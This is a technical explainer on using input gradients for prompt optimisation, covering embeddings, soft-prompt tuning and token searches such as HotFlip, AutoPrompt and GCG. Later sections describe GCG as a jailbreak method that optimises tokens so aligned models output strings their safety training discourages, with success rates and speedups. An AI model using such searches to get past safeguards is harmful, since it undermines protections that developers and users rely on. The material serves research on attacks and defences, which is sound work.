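# Input gradients for prompt optimisation: soft prompts, token search and access to closed language models

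## What is a gradient with respect to a model's input?

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its developers set its general behaviour in training by adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights. Anyone who uses the finished model can still change its output by changing the prompt. Prompt optimisation is the systematic search for an input that makes a chosen output likely, or that gets the most right answers on some task, without changing the weights. Most people do this by rewording the prompt and trying again. Some automatic methods use the main tool of training, the gradient, but apply it to the input instead of the weights.

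When a quantity depends on many numbers, its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number. Each slope is how fast the quantity would rise if that number alone increased slightly. A word in a prompt can't be increased slightly, but the network's first layer provides a way around this problem.

### From text to vectors

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models whose weights the company released. OpenAI built this vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into new entries. Each token has a number, but as Boué (2025) points out in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, the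 number only distinguishes that token from others, so a higher number does not mean more of anything.

The first layer replaces each token's label with a vector. The embedding matrix, E, is a table with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the embedding width. In the gpt-oss models, V is 201,088 and d is 2,880, so E contains about 579 million numbers. A token's row is its input embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of transformer layers, which mix information between positions in the text, and then an output layer, which turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *EmbedGrad*).

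In software, the first layer is a lookup that takes the token's number and fetches the matching row of E. The same step can be written as a matrix multiplication. The token is represented as a one-hot vector, V numbers long, with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by E gives the same row as the lookup, because the zeros remove all the others. Running the model doesn't require this form, but it is useful for calculating gradients. As *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains, picking a row by its number is not differentiable, but a matrix multiplication has derivatives with respect to both of its factors.

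### Forward, backward, and which numbers move

Computing a gradient also requires an objective, a single number to be made smaller or larger. A common choice is the loss on a target text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model gives " Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. A prompt that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.7. The objective can also be something inside the network, such as how strongly one feature responds.

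The forward pass runs the model from the embeddings to the outputs and computes the objective. The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and multiplies slopes together by the chain rule. If a small rise in A raises B by three times as much, and a small rise in B lowers the objective by twice as much, then a small rise in A lowers the objective by six times as much. One backward pass gives the slope of the objective with respect to every number in the computation, including the weights and the inputs. The slopes for the input embedding at one position form the embedding gradient, g, which has d numbers, one for each coordinate of that embedding. If g is (0.5, −1) in a toy model with two coordinates, then raising the first coordinate by 0.01 raises the objective by about 0.005, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01.

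Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, which changes how the model behaves for every user and every prompt. Input gradients come from the same backward pass, but they are used to change the prompt while the weights stay fixed. This distinction predates today's language models. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a trained image classifier, started from a blank image, and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score for a class such as "goose". They described the procedure as similar to training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed.

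In a language model, the two kinds of gradient separate at the table E, and Boué derives both. The first is the gradient with respect to the table itself. For a single position, it has g in the row of that position's token and zeros in every other row. A training step using this gradient would shift the token's meaning wherever it occurs. The second is the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. Training software normally doesn't compute it, because the training text is data and nobody intends to change it. Boué mentions adversarial attacks and interpretability as reasons to keep it.

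### The one-hot gradient is E times g

That second branch has a simple form. Call the one-hot vector o, the input embedding x and the objective L. Since x is the one-hot vector times E, coordinate j of the embedding is

x_j = Σ_i o_i E_ij

where i runs over the vocabulary. Raise entry i of the one-hot vector by a small amount, and coordinate j of the embedding moves by E_ij times that amount. Each unit of movement in coordinate j changes the objective at the rate g_j. Adding up over the d coordinates gives

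∂L/∂o_i = Σ_j E_ij g_j

This is the inner product of row i of E with g. Computing it for every token in the vocabulary gives the one-hot gradient, a vector of length V equal to the matrix product E g. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes the same identity with row vectors, as the embedding gradient times E transposed.

Four tokens and two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let g be (0.5, −1).

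| Token | Row of E | Row times g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) | 0.5 |
| blue | (0, 1) | 0 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) | −1 |
| green | (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) | −1.5 |
| grey | (2, −1) | 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) | 2 |

Suppose the prompt currently has red at this position and the objective is a loss. Swapping red for green changes red's entry in the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and green's from 0 to 1, so the slopes predict a change of −1.5 − 0.5 = −2. The predicted change is −1.5 for blue and +1.5 for grey. Every prediction subtracts red's 0.5, so the scores alone are enough to rank the candidates. These predictions are linear approximations of a nonlinear network. Li and colleagues write out the remaining term, which the scores ignore and which depends on the distance between the two tokens' rows. The gradient g is also specific to one prompt, so changing any token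 in it may change the slopes at every position.

Someone who has E can compute the scores from g by multiplication, and can also recover g from the scores. In the table, the scores of red and blue are the two coordinates of g. In a real model, one can solve for g using the scores of any d tokens whose rows in E are linearly independent. For someone with E, the 201,088 scores at one position in gpt-oss therefore carry no more information than the 2,880 numbers of g.

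Without E, the gradient g = (0.5, −1) gives a direction in which to push a vector but is not enough to choose a colour token. If the rows of E for green and grey were swapped, the same g would make grey the best replacement and green the worst. With only the four scores, one could rank the tokens but not work out which way to push a vector.

The multiplication takes little computation by the standards of these models. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, contrast the input embedding, where the model fetches only the rows it needs, with the output layer, which must go through the whole vocabulary at every step. The one-hot gradient is like the output layer, because computing it uses every row of E. For gpt-oss, this takes about 579 million multiplications per position, about a sixth of the 3.6 billion weights that the smaller of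 the two models uses for each token in a forward pass.

### Why text cannot simply follow the gradient

Using input gradients to change an image is fairly straightforward. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, starts from random noise and uses derivatives to adjust the picture in small steps until a chosen neuron responds strongly. It takes some care to keep meaningless high-frequency patterns from filling the result, but every intermediate step is still an image, because slightly changing a pixel's brightness produces another valid pixel.

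After a small gradient step, a token's embedding no longer matches any row of E. For example, a step of size 0.1 from red, (1, 0), against the gradient to lower the loss gives (0.95, 0.1). No token has that embedding, so no text corresponds to it. Rounding to the nearest row returns red, as it does for every step size below two thirds in this example. A step of size 1 reaches (0.5, 1), which rounds to blue, although green had the better score. Real vocabularies have far more rows, but their embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so a small step has practically no chance of ending exactly on a row.

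The one-hot vector has the same problem. A small step from it produces a mixture, such as nine tenths "red" and one tenth "green", that nobody can type. Cardoso and colleagues write that the discreteness of text "precludes direct gradient-based updates".

An experiment by Hou and colleagues shows the gap between vectors and text. They started with the embeddings of an ordinary instruction asking a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to reason step by step. They then used gradients to adjust those vectors while keeping all the model's weights fixed. Accuracy on the Math500 benchmark rose from 14.74% to 58.96%. Yet each adjusted vector's best match in the vocabulary was still the token it had started from, so the optimised prompt converted back to the original text, word for word. Part of the gain came from reducing repetition, since the untuned model often got stuck on its last phrase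 and the tuned vectors nearly eliminated this. But whatever the vectors contributed lay between the rows of E, and turning them back into words would have lost it.

### What people do with input gradients

Three lines of work deal with this obstacle in different ways. Soft-prompt tuning follows the embedding gradient and feeds the resulting vectors straight into the network, whether or not they match any token. Token search keeps the prompt as text and uses the one-hot gradient only to pick which token replacements to try. One example is the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) method of Zou, Wang and colleagues, described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They credit the gradient step to two earlier methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt. The search for feature-activating inputs changes the objective from a target output to the response of some direction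 inside the network, to find out what that direction responds to.

All of this requires access to the model's internals. Many of the most capable models are closed, so outsiders can only send text to the provider's servers and get text back. Some providers also return probabilities for the text that the model has produced. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) report that they know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the full probability distribution over the vocabulary, or the probability of a token that the user picks. They also know of none that gives internal states.

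A user of a closed language model cannot supply their own vector, because the text box accepts only tokens. Any backward pass runs on the provider's machines, and neither g nor E leaves them. The vocabulary is partly public. The tokenizer that OpenAI published with gpt-oss extends the one behind its closed model GPT-4o, so an outsider can look up a GPT-4o token's number, but not the corresponding row of E.

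## What does soft-prompt tuning need from the model?

Soft-prompt tuning is the most direct use of the embedding gradient because it doesn't require converting the result back into text. The prompt is a short sequence of trainable vectors, and the model's weights stay fixed.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, using reviews with known labels. Someone chooses the number of trainable vectors, m, and sets their starting values. Each training step then has four parts.

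1. The model looks up the embeddings of a review's tokens, and the m vectors go in front of them.
2. The forward pass runs on the combined sequence, and the loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct label.
3. The backward pass produces a gradient g at every position. Training keeps the m gradients at the trainable vectors and ignores those at the review's own tokens.
4. Each trainable vector p moves a small distance against its own gradient, from p to p − ηg, where η is the step size.

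The next step uses another review and the same m vectors. Most software averages the gradients over a batch of reviews, so the vectors move towards values that help with the task in general. The updated vectors match no token, but this doesn't matter because they go directly into the network at the next step.

Soft-prompt tuning trains few values. In a model with an embedding width of 4,096, such as Llama-3.1-8B, 20 vectors contain 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, or about one for every 100,000 weights. The work in a training step doesn't shrink by the same factor, because the chain rule has to go back through every layer to reach the input, which requires keeping intermediate results in memory, as in ordinary training. Soft-prompt tuning needs less computation and memory than ordinary training because it doesn't compute gradients for billions of weights or store the records that an optimiser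 would keep for each of them.

### A few vectors against a whole model

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, showed that this procedure could compete with retraining the whole model if the model was large enough. They froze Google's T5 models in five sizes, the largest with 11 billion weights, and trained a separate prompt for each of the eight language-understanding tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. By default, they used 100 vectors per prompt and trained for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step. In the smaller models, the prompts did clearly worse than tuning all the weights. The gap shrank as model size increased, and at 11 billion weights the prompts matched even a model tuned on all the tasks together.

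The largest model was also the least sensitive to the number of prompt vectors and their starting values. It worked well with a single vector, while most other sizes needed more than one, and going beyond 20 added little. In smaller models, random starting values did worse than the embeddings of real words, but in the largest they did equally well.

Lester and colleagues trained T5 further before freezing it, because its original training had taught it to fill gaps marked by special tokens. They trained it for up to 100,000 more steps on continuing ordinary text. Without this extra training, some mid-sized models never produced a valid label on many tasks and scored zero. A prompt could steer these models towards a task, but it could not reliably override behaviour learned in their original training.

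Leaving the weights alone helped when the test data differed from the training data. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on six other sets of questions. On questions from school textbooks, the prompt scored 66.8 for overlap with the correct answers, against 54.3 for full tuning. Full tuning was slightly better on two of the six sets.

### Variants that need other gradients

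For P-tuning, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, trained a small neural network to produce the prompt vectors instead of adjusting each one separately. They argued that independent vectors with random starting values would get stuck near where they began, and that the vectors in a prompt should depend on one another. After training, they kept the network's output and discarded the network. They also spread the vectors through the text, for example three before the subject of a sentence and three after it.

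One of their tests used a frozen model to complete factual sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". With handwritten prompts, the language model BERT-base got 31.1% right. AutoPrompt, the gradient-guided token search mentioned above, reached 43.3%, and P-tuning reached 48.3%. On this task, P-tuning therefore achieved gains that a search restricted to real tokens, or at least AutoPrompt's search, could not.

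Training the small network requires gradients for its own weights, but someone who received g from another computer could compute these locally with one more application of the chain rule. On SuperGLUE, however, Liu and colleagues tuned the language model's weights along with the prompt, which requires gradients for the language model's weights too.

In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang placed trainable vectors in front of the text at every layer, whereas soft-prompt tuning places them only at the input. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a prefix of 20 positions has about 2.6 million trained numbers, 32 times as many as a soft prompt of the same length. According to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), training these vectors directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them with a small network that they later discarded. Their method performed nearly as well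 as full tuning while training 0.1% as many parameters.

A single backward pass computes all the gradients that prefix tuning uses, but most of them are with respect to activations inside the network. An interface for prefix tuning would therefore have to return more than the input gradient g, and accept vectors inside the network as well as at the input.

| Method | What training changes | Gradients needed | Where vectors enter |
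|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | The vectors | g at their positions | Input |
| P-tuning, frozen model | A small network that produces the vectors | g at their positions | Input |
| P-tuning with model tuning | The small network and the model's weights | g and weight gradients | Input |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors at every layer | Gradients at every layer | Every layer |

### Soft prompts and reinforcement learning

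Recent work applies soft prompts to reasoning models. Developers usually improve these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) uses this method with the model's weights frozen, so training changes only the soft prompts.

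A right-or-wrong mark isn't differentiable, so it can't serve directly as the objective. The standard solution is to use the marks to weight the attempts. If one of four attempts is correct, the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average gives 0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others, and dividing these by their standard deviation gives the weights. The objective is roughly the weighted sum of the attempts' log-probabilities. It is differentiable, so the backward pass can compute its gradient with respect to the soft prompt.

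Xu and colleagues used prompts of 32 vectors. Each started as the embeddings of a written strategy, such as splitting a problem into cases. An extra reward encouraged different prompts to produce recognisably different solutions. They gave each test problem four attempts, two under each of two prompts. These are their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in per cent:

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | At least one of four correct |
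|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No prompt | 30.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Written strategies, untrained | 27.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained soft prompts | 50.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | All weights trained | 59.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No prompt | 33.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Written strategies, untrained | 33.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained soft prompts | 41.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | All weights trained | 65.3 | 74.2 |

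The written strategies had almost no effect, so the gains came from training the vectors. Training all the weights still gave much better average accuracy, especially in the larger model, although it took three to six times as many GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trained prompts could also be a starting point for later reinforcement learning on the weights, because the attempts they produce are more varied and more often correct, but their experiments train only the prompts.

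The shortfall does not seem to come from the vectors having too little capacity. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected correct answers from models that other teams had improved by reinforcement learning. For each model, they then trained 256 vectors to make the version from before reinforcement learning produce the same answers. Across 23 combinations of model and task, with models of 7 to 35 billion weights, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22. It raised the share of real software bugs that one model fixed from 24.9% to 45.7%, compared with 44.1% for the model with retrained weights. Some of these scores are inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best version of a prompt using the same benchmarks they report.

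A second experiment avoided that choice by always using the final version of each prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained four prompts separately, for mathematics, code, science and following instructions, then placed all four in front of the question. The average score rose from 50.4 to 67.8, level with a method that retrains the weights on all four subjects. Even a prompt of 32 vectors, the length Xu and colleagues used, recovered 90% of the gain in one mathematics test. The results probably differ because good vectors exist but are hard to find by trial and error, and much easier to find when there are good answers to imitate.

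### Long texts in a single vector

Soft prompts can also be used to store text. A vector is trained to minimise the loss on one passage, so that the frozen model reproduces it word for word. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, trained a single vector to reproduce the first token of a passage, then the first two, and so on until training could no longer produce a perfect copy. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector held 1,438 tokens of a book on average.

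Adding tokens one by one matters because a mistake near the start causes errors in everything after it. When Tarasov and colleagues trained a vector on 1,568 tokens at once, the model predicted 99.96% of the tokens correctly when it saw the true text before each one, but reproduced only 40% on average when it continued from its own output.

The model can already predict much of a book from the preceding words, so the vector only has to supply the rest. It lowered the loss by about three bits per token, or 4,400 bits per passage, well below the 65,536 bits that a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold.

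But such a vector is a poor summary. Tarasov and colleagues placed one before the full passage it encoded and asked the model to choose the most sensible ending. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy recovered when they stopped the rest of the text from attending to the vector in the first several layers, but the model could then no longer reproduce the passage. The training loss measured only copying, so it did not penalise a vector for disrupting the model in other ways.

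### The exact requirements

All these experiments ran on open models, but soft-prompt tuning uses only a small part of what an open model provides. It needs g at the chosen positions (m × d numbers per step), an objective that the user can define, and embedding injection, meaning that the model accepts the user's own vectors in place of tokens.

Training a soft prompt to label reviews, imitate a better model or store a passage uses the log-probability of a given text. Reinforcement learning also uses log-probabilities, with a weight for each attempt. An interface that accepted a target text and a weight for each token would therefore support nearly everything described so far. Reinforcement learning would also need samples from the model under the current soft prompt, and usually their probabilities.

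Soft-prompt tuning needs injection from the second training step onwards. The first g can come from a real token, but the updated vector matches no token, so getting the next g requires running the model on that vector. An interface that returned gradients but accepted only text would allow only one step. Injection is also needed to use the finished prompt. Methods that tune soft prompts without gradients still need injection, though they don't need g.

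The model must also stay the same. Zhang and colleagues note that a soft prompt works only with the model it was trained on, so moving to a new model means training again. If a provider replaced the weights but kept the product name, it could ruin its users' soft prompts without warning.

Soft-prompt tuning does not require the embedding matrix E, because the user can send ordinary text as tokens and the provider's machine can look up their embeddings. E is useful for starting from the embeddings of real words, as Xu and colleagues did, and for comparing a finished vector with the vocabulary. Someone without E could start from random numbers of about the right size. Starting this way lowered accuracy in the smaller T5 models but had no measurable effect in the largest.

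### Why the nearest words mislead

With E, anyone can list the tokens closest to each trained vector. Lester and colleagues did this and found hints of meaning, though the tokens made little sense when read in order. The five nearest tokens to a vector were often related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". A prompt for a question set with many science questions had "science" and "technology" among its nearest tokens.

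Even when the tokens nearest to a soft prompt form a sensible text, that text can be unrelated to what the prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) picked 62 texts that had nothing to do with the task, including instructions for other tasks and sentences from the web. They trained soft prompts on five classification tasks, with an added penalty for moving away from the embeddings of the chosen text. On average, the nearest tokens reproduced about 94% of the text, and accuracy was less than 2% lower than without the penalty. For one prompt, the nearest tokens exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet the model used it to sort news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. For another, trained to judge sentiment, the nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

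Khashabi and colleagues also tried prompts that translated to correct descriptions of the task, but these did no better than the ones that translated to irrelevant text. It was hard to keep both the chosen words and the accuracy when the prompt had only four vectors, but easier in larger models. The largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost only 0.2% in accuracy on one task, compared with 1.2% for the smallest.

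The explanation is partly geometric. Each token has a region of vectors that are closer to it than to any other token, and rounding turns all of them into that token. The network applies many layers of computation to the exact vector, so two vectors in the same region can lead to very different outputs. For example, the instruction tuned by Hou and colleagues improved accuracy fourfold while still rounding to its original words.

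A soft-prompt vector can move far from its starting token and still have that token as its nearest word. Zhang and colleagues found that in six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors kept their starting token as the nearest word. In five of the six, however, the vectors' typical cosine similarity to that token was only 0.25 to 0.34, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is possible because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a vector can lose most of its resemblance to its starting token and still resemble every other token less. In such cases the nearest word mainly indicates where training began.

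Zhang and colleagues learned more from the soft prompt's effects. On 100 mathematics questions, they compared the model's predictions with those of the improved model it was imitating. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the difference. It made tokens such as "?", "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, which suggests that it made the model check its intermediate results. Yet the instructions they wrote telling the model to check its work closed at most 2.1% of the difference.

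One possible reason is that soft prompts work differently inside the network. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model's internal activations separated sentences of different categories. Worked examples in the prompt improved this separation from the early and middle layers onwards. Soft prompts left those layers almost unchanged and acted mainly in the later layers, where the model prepares its output. If this holds more widely, a text with the same effect as a given soft prompt may not exist, and looking for better neighbours in E would not help.

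*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes one exception, using soft prompts for a model that finds objects in pictures. Replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token, or with the nearest embedding of an image patch, kept most of the improvement. This was a vision-language model adapted from a few examples, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning tasks. Rounding is still worth testing before ruling it out, since the test only requires running the model with the rounded prompt and measuring the score.

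*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) proposes training a separate model to translate soft prompts into natural language, which avoids assuming that each vector corresponds to one word. Some token searches also round vectors as they run, but they check the resulting text, so they don't depend on the rounding being faithful.

### Tuning on the provider's machines

The provider of a closed model has the access that outsiders lack, so it could tune soft prompts for its customers. In hosted tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs every forward and backward pass. The provider then stores the trained vectors and gives the customer a handle, a name to include in later requests. When a request includes the handle, the provider's software puts the vectors in front of the text.

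Serving soft prompts would add little computation. Lester and colleagues pointed out that requests with different soft prompts can share one copy of the model and even one batch. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a single GPU, processing 32 requests at a time, each with a different soft prompt. The GPU produced 715 tokens per second, compared with 721 without soft prompts. With LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices inside the network, it produced 299.

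Hosted tuning meets all the requirements on the provider's side. The customer benefits from the gradient and the injected vectors, but does not receive g and cannot choose the vectors. The objective is whatever the provider offers, in the simplest case the loss on the uploaded answers. A customer could perhaps store a passage in one vector by uploading that passage as the only example, but could not use a handle to raise the activation of an internal feature or to rank replacement tokens.

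The customer also can't see what the prompt has learned, and a list of its nearest words would not reliably show it. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows its customers a harmless translation of the prompt into words. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority group, and a customer who tested it on a few applications might not notice.

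## How does a gradient help choose a token?

Someone who can only type text can't use a soft prompt, so they need a hard prompt, which is made of actual tokens. Suppose we want to find 20 tokens that make an open model write "The library opens at nine." The objective is the loss on that sentence. A person could just ask the model to repeat this sentence, but search is useful when nobody knows what to ask.

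The obvious search starts from any 20 tokens, tries every possible replacement of a single token, keeps the best one and repeats. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, that takes about 4 million forward passes before the first token changes. The gradient gives a rough value for each of the 4 million replacements after one backward pass.

### The first-order estimate

Replacing token u with token v moves the input embedding at that position from row E_u to row E_v. Imagine making the move gradually, along the straight line between the two rows. By the chain rule, the objective starts to change at a rate of (E_v − E_u) · g, where the unit is the whole length of the line. If the slope stayed the same all the way across, the total change would be

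L(v) − L(u) ≈ (E_v − E_u) · g

where L(v) is the objective with v at that position and every other token unchanged. The right-hand side is v's entry in the one-hot gradient minus u's entry, which is the subtraction behind the predictions for red, blue, green and grey above.

In a real network, the slope changes between the two rows. If g can change by at most M per unit of distance, the estimate can be wrong by at most ½M times the squared distance between the rows. Doubling the length of a jump in the same direction therefore doubles the estimate but quadruples the error bound. Nobody knows a useful value of M for a large language model, so the bound can't confirm that the estimate for any particular replacement is accurate. It does give a reason to trust estimates for long jumps less than those for short ones.

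### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find a few character replacements that would make a classifier wrong. The classifier read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. The paper wrote each replacement, or flip, as a vector with −1 at the old character's entry, 1 at the new one's and 0 everywhere else. The slope of the loss in that direction is the first-order estimate. One forward and one backward pass gave estimates for every possible flip in the article, and the search chose the flips with the largest estimated increase in loss.

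To make several flips, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps a small number of partly altered texts and extends each of them. They recomputed the gradient after every flip but ranked the texts by the sum of their estimated changes, without measuring the loss for the alternatives. This misled the classifier after changing 4.18% of the characters on average. Misleading a classifier by replacing whole words was harder. When they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, they found 41 successful examples, 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

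In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that would have the same effect in front of any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples and used it to estimate how each possible token would change the loss. For each position, they took the k tokens with the best estimates, put each into the sequence and measured the actual loss on the batch. Three words found this way cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

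*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same combination to improve a model's answers. Its prompt for labelling film reviews consisted of the review, a few free tokens and a blank for the model to fill in. At each step, the search chose one free position and used the gradient to shortlist 10 or 100 tokens for it. It then ran the model with each of them and kept the best. The gradient came from one batch of reviews and the exact scores from another, which made the search less likely to choose a token that worked only on the reviews used to compute the gradient.

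With these prompts, the model RoBERTa-large labelled 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. The best free tokens were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Some of these words are obviously connected with films, but nobody would have written them as an instruction. The estimate and the exact scores measure only the effect on the label, not whether the text is readable.

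### One step of GCG

AutoPrompt fixes the position to change before it evaluates the candidate tokens. Zou and colleagues removed this restriction in GCG and changed little else. One GCG step on the library sentence works as follows.

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt followed by the target sentence. This gives an embedding gradient g_i at each position i of the prompt.
2. At each position, multiply E by g_i and shortlist the k tokens with the lowest scores.
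3. Make B candidate prompts. Each is a copy of the current prompt with one replacement, for which the search picks a position at random and then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run a forward pass on each candidate, again followed by the target sentence, to get its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the current prompt, and return to step 1.

Written as mathematics, with x for the current prompt, S_i for the shortlist at position i and x⁽ᵇ⁾ for candidate b, the step is

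S_i = the k tokens v with the smallest E_v · g_i

x ← the x⁽ᵇ⁾ with the smallest L(x⁽ᵇ⁾), for b = 1, …, B

The gradient has no influence after step 2. Every token on a shortlist has the same chance of a trial, and the search chooses between the candidates it tries by their exact loss alone. The estimates therefore don't have to be accurate, as long as the shortlists contain good replacements more often than random draws from the vocabulary would.

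Step 5 compares the candidates only with one another, so the best one replaces the current prompt even when this raises the loss. Accepting a higher loss can help the search leave a prompt that no single replacement improves, but the last prompt may not be the best one found.

The same steps work when the objective is something other than a fixed sentence. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) kept GCG's search but had the model generate several responses at each step, graded them, and weighted each response's log-probability by its grade. The objective can also be the activation of a feature inside the model.

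Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt by using each to try to make a model produce, word for word, 100 strings that safety training discourages. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG succeeded on 88 strings with Vicuna-7B, and AutoPrompt on 25. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57 and AutoPrompt on 3.

The settings may explain why such a small change mattered. Both methods used a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and batches of 512 candidates. AutoPrompt drew each batch from a single position, so half of the batch was redundant. If that position already held a good token, the whole step was wasted. GCG spread its batch over 20 positions, with about 26 candidates at each.

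### Which positions to change

GCG treats all positions alike, although the first-order estimate distinguishes between them. The current token's score, E_u · g, doesn't affect the ranking of replacements within one position, but it differs between positions. If the score is high, almost any replacement looks like an improvement, whereas if it is very low, any estimated improvement is small.

In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that the winning replacements in 1,000 steps of GCG were usually at positions where the current token had a positive score. They restricted the search to those positions and changed several tokens at a time, which made GCG up to 1.5 times as fast without lowering its success rate.

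Zero is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, however. Adding the same vector to every row of E, and having the next layer subtract it, would not change the model's behaviour. The differences between rows would also stay the same, and so would every first-order estimate. But all the scores at a position would shift up or down together, and positive ones could become negative. The sign of a score is a useful rule of thumb for the models that Li, Hao and colleagues tested, but the estimated improvement at each position has a firmer basis.

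Changing several tokens at once also has a drawback, because the estimate ignores how the replacements affect each other. The estimate for two replacements is the sum of their separate estimates, since g at each position is computed with the original token at the other. Suppose that "opens" and "closes" would each help the library prompt if placed at position 7 or position 8. The sum for a prompt containing both words would include both gains, although the second word might cancel the benefit of the first. If only one token is replaced at a time, the next backward pass computes g with the new token in place.

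### Several prompts, several models

A prompt that works in only one context is often of little use. Someone might want the 20 tokens to produce the library sentence after any of 25 questions about opening hours. For this, GCG adds up the one-hot gradients from all the questions before making the shortlists, and adds up the losses before choosing a candidate. Zou and colleagues first scaled each gradient to a length of 1, so that no single question could dominate the sum. They also got better results by starting with one question and adding another only after the prompt worked for those already included.

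The same addition works across models that share a tokenizer. Each model's one-hot gradient has V entries in the same order, so the entries for "nine" can be added even if the models have different embedding widths. Embedding gradients can't be added directly, because coordinate 50 of one model's embedding has no particular relation to coordinate 50 of another's, so each model's g has to be multiplied by that model's own E first.

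### What the search costs

By default, Zou and colleagues optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps, with k = 256 and B = 512. This required 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward passes for exact scoring, and 500 backward passes, each with its own forward pass. Even if a backward pass took three times as long as a forward pass, the backward passes would account for less than 1% of the computation.

The shortlists at one step contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 replacements, and the search tests at most 512 of them, or a tenth, before it recomputes the gradient. The gpt-oss vocabulary allows roughly 4 million replacements, so the search tests at most about one in 7,900 of them per step.

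Given these proportions, a better ranking could save a great deal of computation, because a smaller batch would be enough to find an equally good replacement. Computing the gradient less often would save almost no computation.

### Direction and length

One proposal for a better ranking starts from the observation that the first-order estimate mixes two things. In the colour example, the prompt has red, (1, 0), at some position, and g is (0.5, −1). The loss falls fastest in the opposite direction, (−0.5, 1). The estimate for any replacement can be written as

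estimated change = −(length of g) × (distance moved) × (cosine of the angle between the move and the downhill direction)

The length of g is 1.12 for every candidate, so the differences come from the other two factors. The values in the last column of this table are assumed, to show what exact scoring might find.

| Replacement for red | Move | Distance | Cosine | Estimated change | Exact change |
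|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (−2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.80 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| blue | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.95 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| grey | (1, −1) | 1.41 | −0.95 | +1.5 | not tested |

Blue lies closer to the downhill direction, but green has the best estimate because it is further away. Estimates can also be less accurate over a greater distance, and here the error is 2.2 for green and 0.6 for blue.

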